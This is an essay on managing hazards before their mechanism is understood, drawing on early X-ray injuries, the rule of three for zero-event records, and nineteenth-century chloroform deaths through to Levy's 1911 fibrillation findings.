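# Managing hazards before a theory exists to recognize them

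## What it means to manage a hazard without a theory

In the years after Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in 1895, operators often checked a tube by holding a hand in the beam and looking at the bones on a fluorescent screen. Many adjusted their exposures this way "with catastrophic consequences", writes Balter, who prepared a history of the technique for the American Association of Physicists in Medicine. Burns appeared within months and cancers within years, but for some time nobody could establish whether the rays themselves caused these injuries.

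A hazard is anything that can cause harm, whether or not anyone has recognized it, so X-rays were a hazard from the first day. Their operators lacked an explanatory theory, meaning an account of how the hazard causes harm that is good enough to predict harm under untried conditions. They had to rely on precautions, which are practical rules for limiting harm that a person can follow without knowing the mechanism. Doctors using anesthetics and radium were in much the same position, as were the makers of the refrigerant gases called CFCs. Developers testing frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, are in that position now. Which precautions reduce harm in these conditions, which fail, and why?

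### What a theory is for

A theory of a hazard helps people recognize that a harm exists, measure exposure to it, and control it. People have sometimes done each of these things without a theory.

People can recognize a hazard from the timing of its effects alone. Doll (1995), in *Hazards of ionising radiation*, recounts the case of an early experimenter who exposed his abdomen to X-rays for two hours a day and developed pain and diarrhea. The symptoms cleared after a fortnight in the country, came back when he resumed his experiments, and disappeared once he shielded his body with lead. By 1897, he had recognized the harm and found a way to prevent it, while his colleagues were still arguing over whether the cause was the rays, electric charges, ultraviolet light, ozone in the tissues or particles of platinum from the tube. According to Doll, it was generally accepted that the rays were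 responsible only after experiments on rats in 1900.

Measuring a hazard requires only something that reacts to it consistently. Lambert, in *Radiation*, describes how the Boston dentist William Rollins tested the shielding of an X-ray tube by putting a photographic plate outside it. He considered the shielding adequate if the plate had not fogged after seven minutes. Radiologists did not adopt a common unit of exposure until 1928. Rollins could tell from the plate whether much radiation was escaping, but not what amount was safe.

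All of this worked only for harm that people could see. Until 1945, according to Doll, specialists generally believed that avoiding visible tissue damage also avoided the risk of cancer, because they did not accept that mutations caused cancer. Watching for burns could not have corrected that belief. A theory matters most for doses and delays that people do not yet have experience with.

### Degrees of not knowing

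In ordinary speech, "uncertainty" refers to several states of knowledge that call for different responses. The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons*, a chapter that draws on fourteen historical case studies, distinguishes between these states.

Under *risk*, people know the possible outcomes and the odds of each, as with a long-used drug that causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. Under *uncertainty*, they know the possible outcomes but not the odds. A new substitute for that drug, for example, might cause the same reaction at a rate nobody has measured. Under *ignorance*, there are outcomes nobody has thought of. The agency gives the example of CFCs, writing that before 1974 people did not appreciate that an ozone hole was even possible. In all fourteen cases, people had made some assessment of risk but neglected the near certainty that it had missed something.

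The remedy for ignorance also depends on who lacks the knowledge. If the knowledge exists but has not reached the people making the decision, better communication will help. If nobody has it, the agency recommends research, along with technologies diverse and adaptable enough that a bad surprise in one is bearable.

A *dose* is a measured amount of exposure, for example 50 milligrams of the cancer drug cisplatin per square meter of a patient's body surface. *Latency* is the time between exposure and visible harm. *Early X-ray workers* (Kemerink, van Engelshoven and colleagues, 2015) reports an average of about 30 years between starting X-ray work and dying of skin cancer. Latency is easy to underestimate when a hazard is new. A German survey of 1911 put the same interval at nine and a half years, based on ten cases, but people had been working with X-rays for only 15 years, so the slower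 cases had not happened yet.

An *early warning* is the first credible evidence of a harm, whether or not anyone acts on it. *Late lessons from early warnings* (Harremoës, Gee and colleagues, 2001) dates the first one for X-rays to 1896, for asbestos to 1898 and for CFCs to 1974. A *false alarm* is a precaution against a harm that turns out not to exist, such as a town closing its wells over a harmless mineral. The two can be hard to tell apart at the time. In *A Protest against the Fear of Dermatitis*, Stover complained to a Denver medical society in 1898 that "an unfortunate fear of burns from the X-ray" was hampering local surgeons. Stover blamed the fear on lurid newspaper stories, but X-rays did cause burns.

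### What a clean record proves

People who lack a theory often rely on the fact that they have done something many times and nothing has gone wrong. Statistical methods can measure how much evidence of safety that record provides.

Suppose that every case carries the same probability *p* of harm, and that the cases are independent of one another. One case passes without harm with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* cases in a row do so with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The higher the true rate of harm, the less likely a long clean run becomes. The usual upper bound is the rate at which a clean run of that length would happen only 5% of the time:

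(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*. So *np* ≈ 3, and

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

The "rule of three" puts the 95% upper bound on the rate of harm at about 3/*n* after *n* cases without harm. Any higher rate would have produced at least one harm with more than 95% probability.

Suppose a procedure might kill one patient in 3,000. To rule out a death rate that high, a doctor needs 3/*n* to fall to 1/3,000, which takes about 9,000 cases without a death (the exact formula gives 8,986). Few doctors see that many patients. If the true rate is 1 in 3,000, a doctor with 1,000 cases has a 72% chance of never having seen a death, and can then honestly report that the procedure has always been safe in their experience.

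Common harms can be ruled out with far fewer patients. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench*, rearrange the formula to find how many patients a small trial needs. Up to 31% of patients who receive cisplatin at the dose mentioned above permanently lose some hearing. If seven patients take a protective drug alongside it and none of them loses hearing, the trial has ruled out a rate of 31% at the 90% confidence level. A trial that small would be almost useless for ruling out a harm that affects one patient in 3,000.

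Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder. No series reported a patient losing a limb or dying from an injury to a major blood vessel, but the upper bound on that risk ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the series. Eypasch and colleagues called it premature or even irresponsible to declare such an operation the method of choice based on a single study. Drug regulators require the same calculation when a side effect did not appear in trials, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, although it can make an unobserved side effect look more frequent than it is.

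The bound covers only the harm that somebody looked for, over the time they looked. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who pool medical studies, recommends asking of any report of zero events how thoroughly the investigators searched, how many patients they followed, and for how long. *Early victims of X-rays* (Sansare, Khanna and Karjodkar, 2011) mentions a Dr. Williams who reported in 1897 that he had examined about 250 patients with X-rays and seen no harmful effects. By the rule of three, that record is compatible with a rate of up to 1.2% for injuries that show quickly. It has almost no bearing on cancers that take decades to appear, however many patients Williams had examined by then.

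In the extreme case, there is no evidence of harm because nobody has looked for it. British officials faced with BSE, the cattle disease first identified in 1986, cited the absence of evidence that cows passed it to their calves. According to the European Environment Agency, research on this question began only in 1989 and eventually showed that they did. Until then, no animals had been studied for this, so the lack of observed cases put no upper limit on how often it happened.

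How independent the cases are matters as much as how many there are. Nine thousand operations by one skilled team on healthy adults are evidence about that team and those adults. If the danger depends on something all the cases share, such as a low dose or a cool room, more cases of the same kind add very little. Without a theory to show which differences matter, it is safest to apply a clean record only to conditions very like those that produced it.

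Another fair objection is that the rule of three is too pessimistic, because it ignores what people already knew. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, work through a textbook example in which a new contrast agent, a substance that makes organs visible on X-rays, has caused no serious reaction in its first 167 patients. The rule gives an upper bound of 1.8%, but the agent it replaces causes a reaction in only 0.15% of patients. Suppose a doctor takes 0.15% as a best guess for the new agent and is 95% sure that the true rate is below 0.75%. After 167 patients without a serious reaction, the doctor can be 95% sure that the rate is below 0.11%, about a sixteenth of the rule's bound.

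Winkler and colleagues are right that throwing away knowledge is no virtue, and their own example shows that it can do damage. Smith's newborn daughter was the first to test positive in an experimental screening program, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The best estimate from all the available knowledge put the chance that she had the disorder at 5.3%. Taking the rule's upper bound as the test's false-positive rate, a seemingly cautious choice, lowered that figure to 1.8% and so made the danger to her look smaller.

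The objection is weaker for hazards without a theory. The lower bound for the contrast agent rests on the judgment that the new agent resembles the old one, and a theory is what would support that judgment. When people can't say what makes a thing dangerous, they can't be sure which older things it resembles. There is also no neutral starting assumption. Winkler and colleagues show that after ten clean cases, starting assumptions meant to express no prior knowledge lead to upper bounds anywhere from almost zero to 24%.

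### Five questions to ask of any hazard

Some hazards are far more forgiving of ignorance than others. Five questions bring out most of the difference.

1. How soon does the harm appear? A burn that shows within weeks gives its victim a reason to stop. Some X-ray workers believed themselves insensitive to the rays because they noticed no serious injury, Kemerink and colleagues report, and when the skin finally broke down, giving up the work brought little benefit.

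2. Can people trace it to its cause? Even a sore hand can mislead. In 1896 an employee of a Boston maker of X-ray tubes, whose job was to test them, put the itching and burning in his left hand down to chemicals. Leukemia is much harder, because people who never go near an X-ray tube get it too. Doctors reported cases among radiation workers in 1911, but Doll finds no strong statistical evidence until 1944, when a comparison of death notices attributed 4.57% of radiologists' deaths to leukemia against 0.44% of other physicians' deaths.

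3. Can anyone measure the exposure? If not, a rule such as "use as little as possible" is hard to teach and impossible to check. Lambert names the lack of an agreed unit as a real obstacle for those who wanted effective standards of protection before 1928.

4. Can anyone undo it? People can often judge this before they know what the harm will be. A chemical that resists breakdown and spreads everywhere will take many years to clear, whatever it turns out to do, and the European Environment Agency argues that regulators could have treated persistence as a warning sign in its own right.

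5. Who bears it? An operator with a hand in the beam at least feels the result. Harremoës and colleagues observe that the costs of prevention are usually tangible, short-term and easy to assign, while the costs of failing to act are vaguer, later and more widely spread. If the people who would pay for a precaution are not the ones it protects, an early warning may change nothing.

### The cases people remember

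Anyone who learns from past hazards is working with a biased sample, because suspected hazards that proved mild left no memorials, few lawsuits and hardly any histories. Harremoës and colleagues describe their own cases as "well-known hazards", and a collection chosen that way cannot show how often an early warning turns out to be right.

Reporting also distorts the record within a single case. In 1902 the Boston doctor E. A. Codman reviewed 88 published X-ray injuries and found that 55 dated from 1896 and only one from 1901. Better protection may explain the drop, but Sansare and colleagues point out that burns had also stopped being news, so doctors may have reported only the unusual ones.

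A sample that contains only victims can sometimes be corrected by estimating how many people were exposed. A German memorial book gives the biographies of 404 people who died from early work with radiation, but nobody had counted how many people did that work. Kemerink and colleagues estimated the number with a method that ecologists use for animal populations. They took the people in the book who were active in a given year and checked what share of them appeared on a professional society's membership list. If a tenth of the known victims are on the list, then the list probably holds about a tenth of all X-ray users, so the total is about ten times the length of the list. This assumes that victims were as likely as other users to join the society, which was only roughly true. By this method, the United States had about 600 medical X-ray users in 1903, and someone who took up the work in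 the first years of the century had an estimated 1–2% risk of eventually dying from it. For those who began in 1896 the estimate is 10–25%, though Kemerink and colleagues call the figures for that year somewhat speculative.

Most historical hazards have no such book or list. Precautions that worked are missing from the record too, because historians have little to say about a disaster that never happened. The remembered cases are therefore decent evidence of how particular precautions fared against real dangers, but they don't reliably show how often new technologies turn out to be dangerous.

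## Ether and chloroform, 1846–1911: deaths without an agreed cause

In October 1846 the Boston dentist William Morton gave ether to a patient before an audience of surgeons, and within months surgeons across Europe were using it. In 1847 James Young Simpson, an Edinburgh obstetrician looking for something better than ether, tried chloroform on the advice of a Mr. Waldie of Liverpool. Chloroform soon almost replaced ether throughout Europe, as the London physician John Snow recorded in *On the fatal cases of inhalation of chloroform* (1849).

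Hardly anyone could say what either drug did inside the body. Ether dissolves fat, so the German investigators von Bibra and Harless proposed in 1847 that it worked by dissolving fat out of the brain, and they reported finding some of that fat in the liver. B. Raymond Fink cites this as an example of the period's misguided thinking in *Selected Studies of the Nineteenth Century in Physiology and Pharmacology*, part of the History of Anesthesiology Reprint Series. The French physiologist Flourens learned more by giving dogs ether until they died. The dogs lost their faculties in a fixed order: intelligence, balance, feeling, movement, and finally the function of the medulla oblongata, the part of the brainstem that drives breathing. This sequence described an overdose well but gave no sign that a patient might die in some other way.

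### Hannah Greener and the rival explanations

The first person known to have died under chloroform was Hannah Greener, who was fifteen. On January 28, 1848, near Newcastle, she inhaled about a teaspoonful from a cloth so that a surgeon could remove a toenail. In half a minute her arm was rigid and she seemed insensible. When the operation began she kicked, and her lips suddenly went white. She was dead two minutes later.

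Sir John Fife blamed the congestion found in her lungs. Simpson thought she had choked on brandy that somebody gave her as she was dying. Other doctors supposed the vapor or the cloth had kept air out of her lungs. Snow believed she had received an overdose, because the air she breathed probably contained 10 or 15% chloroform vapor when about 5% would have been enough.

Snow used two linnets to test the idea that chloroform killed by suffocation. He evaporated twelve grains of chloroform in a jar of 100 cubic inches, which made the air about 9% chloroform, and put the first bird inside. It died in half a minute, although the jar held enough air to keep it comfortable for ten minutes or more. He then evaporated the same quantity in a jar six times as large. The second bird staggered, became insensible after two minutes, and recovered soon after he took it out. Both birds had plenty of air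 and the same amount of chloroform, so the strength of the mixture made the difference.

### Snow's method

Snow, now better known for his work on cholera, set out to control how much chloroform reached the blood. He did not know how it acted on nerves, but controlling the dose did not require that knowledge.

Snow began by measuring how much chloroform vapor air can hold, and found 6% at 40°F, 12% at 60°F and 26% at 80°F. A cloth that was tolerable in a cold room could therefore be much more dangerous in a hot one. *Chloroform Anesthesia* (Levy, 1922) compares his figures with values derived from the physicist Regnault's pressure measurements, which are about 10%, 17% and 28% at the same temperatures. Snow's figures were furthest below these at the lower temperatures, so he underestimated the danger of a cool room.

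Snow used the same arithmetic to compare the two drugs. A patient breathing air saturated with chloroform at 60°F would be ready for surgery after 12 breaths, compared with 32 for ether. He concluded that a safe record with ether could not guarantee that chloroform was safe.

Next he built the limit into the equipment. His inhaler had a water jacket that kept the chloroform cool, which capped the strength of the vapor, and a valve in the face-piece that let in extra air. Early in January 1848, before anyone had died, he was recommending an apparatus that would dilute the vapor so that patients took at least two minutes to become insensible.

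Snow also needed to know how deeply a patient was under, so he divided anesthesia into degrees that anyone could recognize by watching the patient. From experiments, he estimated how much chloroform an adult's blood held at each degree. He gave the amounts in minims, each about 0.06 milliliters.

| Chloroform in the blood | State of the patient |
|---|---|
| 12 minims | Second degree: the mind wanders and movements are unsteady |
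| 18 minims | Third degree: insensible enough for most operations |
| 24 minims | Fourth degree: completely insensible, muscles relaxed |
| just over 30 minims | Breathing stops |
| 36–37 minims | Heart stops |

So a patient ready for surgery already had half the quantity of chloroform that would stop the heart. The lungs could hold another 10 to 15 minims, which would pass into the blood after the doctor took the cloth away. An extra 12 minims would bring a patient at the third degree to 30, at which breathing might stop, and a patient at the fourth degree to 36, enough to stop the heart. Snow called these numbers approximations, but pointed out that patients visibly sank deeper for about twenty seconds after the inhalation ended.

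Finally, Snow examined the deaths one at a time, asking how each patient had taken the drug, how fast death came, and whether the proposed cause could act that quickly. Obstructed breathing, for example, could not kill as suddenly as chloroform did. He also questioned the reported doses. After a death at Boulogne in 1848, the first account mentioned fifteen to twenty drops, but a judicial examination of the bottle showed that five to eight grams were missing, more than ten times as much. Most members of the Paris Academy of Medicine attributed that death to air in the woman's veins. Snow replied that the air had entered when people trying to revive her inflated her lungs so hard that they tore.

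By 1858, when John Snow finished *On chloroform and other anæsthetics* shortly before his death, the fatal cases filled eighty pages. He then examined the causes others had proposed, including the patient's constitution, a sitting posture, exhaustion from struggling and the shock of the surgeon's knife.

Snow was right that the strength of the vapor mattered, that ether was the safer drug, and that in most fatal cases the patient's heart had stopped suddenly before the breathing failed. He thought the heart stopped because a few breaths of air containing 10 or 12% chloroform could poison it directly. Levy later measured the vapor from ordinary masks and cloths and found that it did not reach such strengths, so most of the deaths must have had some other cause.

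### What stops first, the breathing or the heart?

Doctors wanted to know whether breathing or the heart failed first because the answer determined what they should watch during an operation. If breathing always failed first, a doctor watching the chest would have time to remove the chloroform and give artificial respiration by hand. But if the heart could fail first, the patient might be beyond help while the chest was still moving.

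In Snow's animal experiments, chloroform sometimes stopped the breathing first and sometimes the heart. *The Cause and Prevention of Death from Chloroform* (1852), a journal's summary of his remarks, reports results for dogs, cats and rabbits. With 3 to 5% vapor, the animals died in ten to fifteen minutes, and their hearts kept beating for a minute or so after breathing stopped. With 8% or more, the heart and breathing stopped together, very suddenly. In three experiments the heart stopped first.

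In 1853 the Liverpool surgeon Bickersteth argued, using evidence from animals and near-fatal cases, that breathing always failed first. Within months Edinburgh had its first chloroform death, and Dunsmure reported in *Fatal Case from the Inhalation of Chloroform* (1854) that his patient's pulse had seemed to stop before the breathing. He could not be certain, because he could not see the chest from where he stood. Many reports had this weakness, because the people in the room were trying to save a life and few of them noted the order of events.

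In 1864 a committee of the Royal Medical and Chirurgical Society in London reported on a collection of deaths and on experiments in which it measured blood pressure with a tube of mercury connected to an animal's femoral artery. Chloroform raised the pressure briefly and then lowered it, while fresh air raised it again. Ether lowered it very slightly or not at all. This suggested that chloroform weakened the circulation, but a gradual fall in pressure did not explain sudden deaths well.

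The British Medical Association appointed a second committee, based in Glasgow, in 1877. In *Report on the Action of Anesthetics* (1880), McKendrick, Coats and Newman described how they separated the drugs' effects on the heart from their effects on breathing. They opened the windpipe of a rabbit or dog, kept the animal alive with a pump, exposed its heart and added the drug to the air supply. With chloroform, the right side of the heart swelled with blood, and in rabbits the heart had often virtually stopped within a minute. With ether, the heart was still beating vigorously after an hour.

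The experiment showed that chloroform could stop a heart even when the lungs had enough air. But the pump delivered air saturated with chloroform, several times stronger than a patient requires. The committee instead based its warning about ordinary use on a recording in which a dog's heart slowed abruptly for no obvious reason. It called such sudden and unexpected effects a source of serious danger.

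McKendrick and colleagues hoped to replace chloroform. They tried a dozen other substances on animals, chose one called ethidene dichloride, and compared it with chloroform, giving each to 50 patients. Ethidene worked slightly faster and disturbed the pulse less, but 50 patients were too few to reveal a small risk of death. In 1880 the London anesthetist J. T. Clover reported on 1,877 ethidene cases, including a death from heart failure.

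### The Hyderabad commissions

Edward Lawrie, a British army surgeon who ran the medical school in Hyderabad, thought chloroform's danger to the heart was a myth. The surgeon James Syme had taught him that chloroform was safe as long as somebody watched the patient's breathing. Lawrie persuaded the government of the Nizam, Hyderabad's ruler, to pay for a test.

The first commission experimented on 141 dogs in 1888. One observer kept a finger on the femoral artery, another listened to the heart, and a third watched the breathing and recorded the time. Some dogs inhaled chloroform slowly, and others inhaled it as concentrated as possible. Breathing stopped before the heart in every case. In the eight dogs that inhaled it in the ordinary way until they died, the heart kept beating for nearly three and a half minutes on average after breathing stopped. Artificial respiration succeeded in all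 37 attempts that began about 52 seconds after the last breath, but failed in all 21 that began after the heart had stopped.

British and American medical journals did not accept the result. The Nizam then offered the editors of The Lancet £1,000 to send an expert, and they chose the pharmacologist Thomas Lauder Brunton. Between October and December 1889, the second commission carried out 588 experiments, mostly on dogs and monkeys. It gave chloroform to animals that were fasting or full, drunk on spirits, dosed with morphine, or sick from phosphorus given to weaken their hearts. It pulled teeth and tore out nails to see whether shock would stop the heart. Again, whenever the experimenters gave chloroform until the animal died, breathing stopped before the heart did.

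The commission thought it could also explain the Glasgow recording. It obtained the same trace by closing a dog's nose and mouth, and the trace disappeared after it cut the vagus nerves, which slow the heart. The commission concluded that the Glasgow dog had been half suffocated and that chloroform had played no part in the result.

It then drew up fourteen practical rules for doctors, which said that the person giving chloroform should be guided "entirely by the respiration". It considered inhalers like Snow's unnecessary and even dangerous, because they interfered with breathing and took up attention. It claimed that anyone who followed the rules could give chloroform in any operation "with perfect ease and absolute safety".

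Wood and Hare were among those who replied quickly, publishing recordings from their Philadelphia laboratory in *The Cause of Death from Chloroform* (1890). One dog that inhaled chloroform kept breathing for two minutes after its heart stopped, while in others breathing stopped first. They argued that the Hyderabad experiments provided only negative evidence, and that no number of dogs dying of failed breathing could outweigh one reliable recording of a heart that stopped first. They also suggested, less persuasively, that Indian dogs might differ from American ones.

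They also saw that the promise of absolute safety would make every death somebody's fault. If care could always prevent a death, a coroner's jury could hardly avoid accusing the surgeon of manslaughter when a patient died. Simpson himself was on their list of eminent men who had lost patients to chloroform.

### Levy and death under light chloroform

The explanation for sudden deaths under chloroform came from experiments on cats. In January 1911 Levy, a London doctor and former anesthetist at Guy's Hospital, described to the Physiological Society a form of sudden heart failure he had seen in cats under chloroform. The pharmacologist Arthur Cushny had suggested that he look for ventricular fibrillation, in which the muscle of the heart's main chambers contracts without coordination and pumps no blood, and Levy found it. He could cause the same death by injecting a small dose of adrenaline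 into a lightly anesthetized cat, but it never happened under deep anesthesia.

According to AnimalResearch.info's *Cardiac arrest & ventricular fibrillation*, John Erichsen had already described fibrillation in dogs in 1842. That was five years before Simpson used chloroform. The physiologist John MacWilliam studied it closely in 1887, in animals he had anesthetized, but as Fink points out, his paper omits the name of the anesthetic and he missed the connection with chloroform deaths.

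Levy then reread the reports of 98 deaths collected by the Royal Medical and Chirurgical Society's committee. He judged that overdose could not explain 87% of the deaths, and he found no definite evidence of it in any of them. In 62% of the cases, the report mentioned some sign that the patient was only half conscious when they died.

Levy already had his theory when he read these reports, and many of them were too vague to show what had happened. His further claim that every such death occurs in light anesthesia went beyond the 62%, and he acknowledged that it rested mainly on animal experiments. But other evidence supported his view. An investigator named Wells had measured surprisingly little chloroform in the blood of people who had died under it, and by 1914 MacWilliam had reached nearly the same view from his own work.

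The theory offered an explanation for cases that had puzzled people for sixty years. Greener's kick suggests that she was only lightly anesthetized when the surgeon began. *On the Progress of Etherization* describes a young man at the Beaujon hospital in Paris who woke during an amputation at the hip. The surgeon ordered more chloroform and continued, and about fifteen seconds later the patient was white, with almost no pulse. *Death from Chloroform, in Toronto, C. W.* (1867) records that a jury attributed a death to the effect of the crowded theater and rowdy medical students on the patient's mind. Fear releases adrenaline, so the jury may have been partly right. This evidence does not establish what happened in any of these cases, and a 2002 article about Greener in the journal *Anesthesiology* was still titled *An unexplained death*.

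Levy also concluded that light, intermittent chloroform was more dangerous than an overdose. Levy's list of dangerous moments included struggling, stopping the chloroform, restarting it after the patient had partly recovered, and cutting while the patient was only lightly under. Doctors who gave the drug sparingly were therefore keeping their patients in the most dangerous state, or taking them in and out of it. Because a smaller dose of most poisons is safer, a cautious doctor would give a little chloroform, stop at the first sign of trouble, and give more when the patient stirred. The Hyderabad rules recommended keeping patients under with "occasional inhalations".

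Adrenaline posed the same kind of hidden danger, because surgeons had good surgical reasons to inject it. A healthy 26-year-old man, lightly anesthetized for an operation on his nose, received five minims of a weak adrenaline solution. About a minute later his pulse raced and then disappeared.

Levy's theory finally explained these deaths well enough to predict that a particular injection at a particular depth of anesthesia could kill. Practice still changed slowly. The historian Christopher Lawrence notes that laboratory scientists praised Levy's experiments before anesthetists did, and that chloroform remained in wide use until the 1950s.

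### Why 588 experiments missed it

The Hyderabad commissions were careful, and much of what they reported was true. Breathing fails first in an overdose, and prompt artificial respiration usually works. Levy and a colleague later gave 19 cats severe overdoses and revived 16 of them. Watching the breathing probably saved many patients, which may be one reason Levy found no clear case of overdose among the recorded deaths.

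To find out how chloroform kills, the commissions gave animals increasing amounts until they died. This method produced deaths from overdose, even when the commissions varied the animals' diet, posture or health. But hundreds of patients had died after only a few breaths, and the experiments hardly addressed deaths of that kind.

The commission operated on some half-anesthetized animals and saw no heart fail. But it always put them fully under first and then let them partly recover, so it never tested shock at the start of anesthesia, when sudden death was said to be most likely. *The Report of the Second Hyderabad Chloroform Commission* (1890) acknowledges this gap and says that operating on conscious animals would have caused too much pain for too little chance of a result. The choice of species may also have mattered, because the index to the recorded experiments lists only two on cats,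 the animal in which Levy found fibrillation.

In any case, 588 experiments were too few to rule out sudden heart failure. By the rule of three, seeing none in 588 is compatible with a rate of up to about one in 200, and chloroform was killing patients far less often than that.

The commission also had an answer for every death that seemed to contradict its rule. When a patient's heart appeared to stop suddenly, it argued that the failure had really been gradual and the doctor's attention had wandered. It said that a patient with a diseased heart might have died of fright, and would have died just the same breathing attar of roses. When some animals died by accident during the experiments, it found that nobody had been attending to the chloroform. Each explanation could be true of a particular case, but together they meant that no death in an operating room could count against the rule. The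 commission had some sense of the danger, and its report warned that any mistake would be "all the more fatal and disastrous" because so large a mass of evidence would be hard to disprove.

The rule could mislead when a patient had fibrillation, because breathing carries on after the heart has stopped, until the brain fails for want of blood. *Death from Chloroform* (1859) describes a healthy fifteen-year-old girl who died at a London eye hospital during an operation for a squint. By the time the surgeon noticed that her face had turned livid, she had no pulse. Her nostrils kept moving for at least half an hour, as if she were trying to breathe in.

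### Why doctors kept chloroform

The evidence that ether was safer than chloroform was good by the standards of the time. In 1934 the German surgeon Hans Killian collected statistics that others had compiled. In them, the risk of death was almost five times as high under chloroform (1 in 3,000 to 1 in 6,000) as under ether (1 in 14,000 to 1 in 28,000). Yet from about 1865 to 1920 doctors in Britain and the German-speaking countries used chloroform for 80 to 95% of their anesthetics. Ether was more popular in America.

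Those rates are less reliable than they look, and for much of the period doctors had only lists of deaths. Gibbons, in *Death from Chloroform* (1869), counted 188 deaths, of which 104 were in England and Scotland and 40 in the United States. The French physiologist Claude Bernard suggested that chloroform might seem more dangerous simply because surgeons used it in the great majority of operations. Doctors could not test this reasonable suggestion, or calculate the risk of either drug, without knowing how many people had inhaled each one.

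Reporting was also uneven, probably in a way that made chloroform look safer. Wood and Hare observed that surgeons had every reason to keep quiet about a chloroform death, but could publish an ether death as a rare case and expect no blame. Between them they knew of three chloroform deaths that had never been reported.

Few doctors gave chloroform often enough to notice the difference themselves, and even a whole city could avoid deaths for years by luck. Edinburgh, where Simpson recommended giving it on a simple handkerchief, went six years without one. *Death from Inhalation of Chloroform, in Edinburgh* (1856) still refers to the city's "almost complete immunity" while reporting that a woman who had safely taken chloroform five times before collapsed in a dentist's room within a minute.

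Chloroform had strong practical advantages over ether. In Glasgow, chloroform on a towel made rabbits insensible in about three minutes, while ether took fifteen to twenty. By Snow's measurements, a patient needed less than a tenth as much chloroform as ether by volume, so a doctor had less to carry. Chloroform was also cheap, pleasant to inhale, and usable without equipment. Ether on an open cloth often left the patient half conscious and struggling. The second Hyderabad commission argued that deep anesthesia with ether required an inhaler that shut out the air, and that this made ether just as dangerous as chloroform. Ether also burns easily, which was a serious drawback in a room lit by gas, although a flame also turns chloroform vapor into the poison gas phosgene.

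Doctors could reasonably add that the danger of the anesthetic was small compared with that of a major operation. Snow used ether's "great safety" as a heading in his 1858 book, but still gave over 300 pages to chloroform and fewer than 30 to ether. A surgeon who needed a patient still and insensible within minutes to amputate a leg could also defend choosing chloroform.

That defense is much weaker for minor surgery. Greener had come about a toenail, and the next two patients on Snow's list were having broken teeth and the end of a finger removed. Such patients had little to gain from those few minutes, and they rarely chose the drug. *A Death during the Administration of Chloroform* (1880) reports that a man who was to have a bladder stone removed that year was afraid of chloroform and asked for ether. He had asked several people, but not the surgeon, who gave him chloroform. He leapt from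 the table before he was fully unconscious, struggled violently, and died.

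## X-rays, 1895–1928: visible burns, wrong explanations and early protection

Chloroform killed within minutes and left little for anyone to examine. X-rays marked the skin where everyone could see it, but only days or weeks later. In March 1896 John Daniel, a physicist at Vanderbilt University, persuaded the dean of the medical school to sit for an X-ray picture of his skull. Three weeks later the dean's hair fell out. The people who recorded this found it funny, according to White (2005), in *Who was William Rollins and what can we learn?*

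By August, reports described more serious injuries. *In the Name of Science* (Herzig, 2001) describes Herbert Hawks, a Columbia student who earned money by demonstrating X-rays in a New York department store for two or three hours at a time. He had to stop after four days. The skin came off his hands, his fingernails stopped growing, his eyelashes fell out and his sight got worse. By the end of 1897, 69 cases of skin damage had been reported.

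Elihu Thomson, an American physicist, tested the danger on himself in late 1896. He held one finger of his left hand in the beam for half an hour a day over several days, until it turned red, swelled and hurt badly. (White says it was the index finger, Lambert the little finger.) Thomson warned others to avoid overexposure "or there may be cause for regret when too late". The experiment linked an injury to a known exposure and limited the risk to one finger, though Lambert calls it absurd.

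Clarence Dally, a glassblower in Thomas Edison's laboratory, worked with X-rays from 1896. When one hand hurt too much, he used the other. In 1902 a skin graft failed, doctors found cancer, and surgeons amputated his left hand. They later amputated both arms. Dally died in October 1904, the first American known to have died after prolonged exposure to X-rays. Edison gave up X-ray research. He had told a newspaper in 1903 that a quarter of an inch of lead would be ample protection, and that he would have continued the experiments himself but his wife would not let him.

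### Three explanations and the precautions they suggested

Static electricity was the only one of the many suspected causes to win wide support among doctors. Serwer (1976), in *The Rise of Radiation Protection*, finds that it was the majority view until 1900 and lasted for several years afterward. Doctors had good reasons to believe it. An X-ray tube ran at high voltage, and people sometimes saw faint sparks pass between the tube and the patient's skin. Burns were more common when the tube was close. In Vienna, Leopold Freund showed that high-voltage charges could redden skin and remove hair without X-rays.

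Doctors who blamed the burns on electric charge put a grounded sheet of aluminum or tin between the tube and the patient to carry the charge away. They also moved the tube farther from the patient. Some recommended powering it with a static generator instead of an induction coil. They also warned against ungrounded lead, which they thought would concentrate the charge near the skin.

Thomson tested the electrical explanation in 1898 by covering part of a finger with ungrounded lead and part with grounded metal foil. The result was clear evidence against it, but few doctors changed their minds because they gave more weight to thousands of patients than to an experiment on one finger.

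Robert Kienböck, a young Viennese doctor, found better evidence by accident. He was treating six patients when his tube was punctured, and he replaced it with one that produced more intense X-rays but had a weaker charge around it. All six soon developed skin reactions. In the experiments that followed, a lead mask protected the skin but rubber, which blocks electricity, did not. The edges of the mask's shadow pointed back to the spot in the tube where the X-rays originated.

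Kienböck could also explain why the electrical precautions had seemed to work. Aluminum absorbed some of the X-rays, which delayed and weakened the burn without preventing it. Distance helped because intensity falls with the square of the distance, so doubling the distance from the tube cut the exposure to a quarter. A static generator drove less current through the tube and so produced fewer X-rays. After Dally's case, doctors reported 54 more X-ray cancers between 1903 and 1911, only two of them in France. Serwer thinks France had so few probably because the French kept using static generators. The wrong explanation had therefore led to some useful habits, but its worst effect was to turn people against lead, the best shield they had.

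A second explanation was that some people were unusually sensitive. This suggested giving short, repeated treatments, watching the skin, and stopping when it reddened. The rule limited exposure even when nobody could measure it, but the redness appeared late, so a patient could already have received too much. An organizer of the British Röntgen Society's survey of injuries claimed that an injury took at least three or four times the exposure needed for a picture, and then only in a susceptible patient. A patient who needed three or four pictures could use up that margin.

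The idea was more dangerous for operators, because it encouraged those not yet hurt to think they were immune. C. Edmund Kells, a New Orleans dentist, believed this about himself. He lost three fingers, then the hand, then the arm, and killed himself in 1928.

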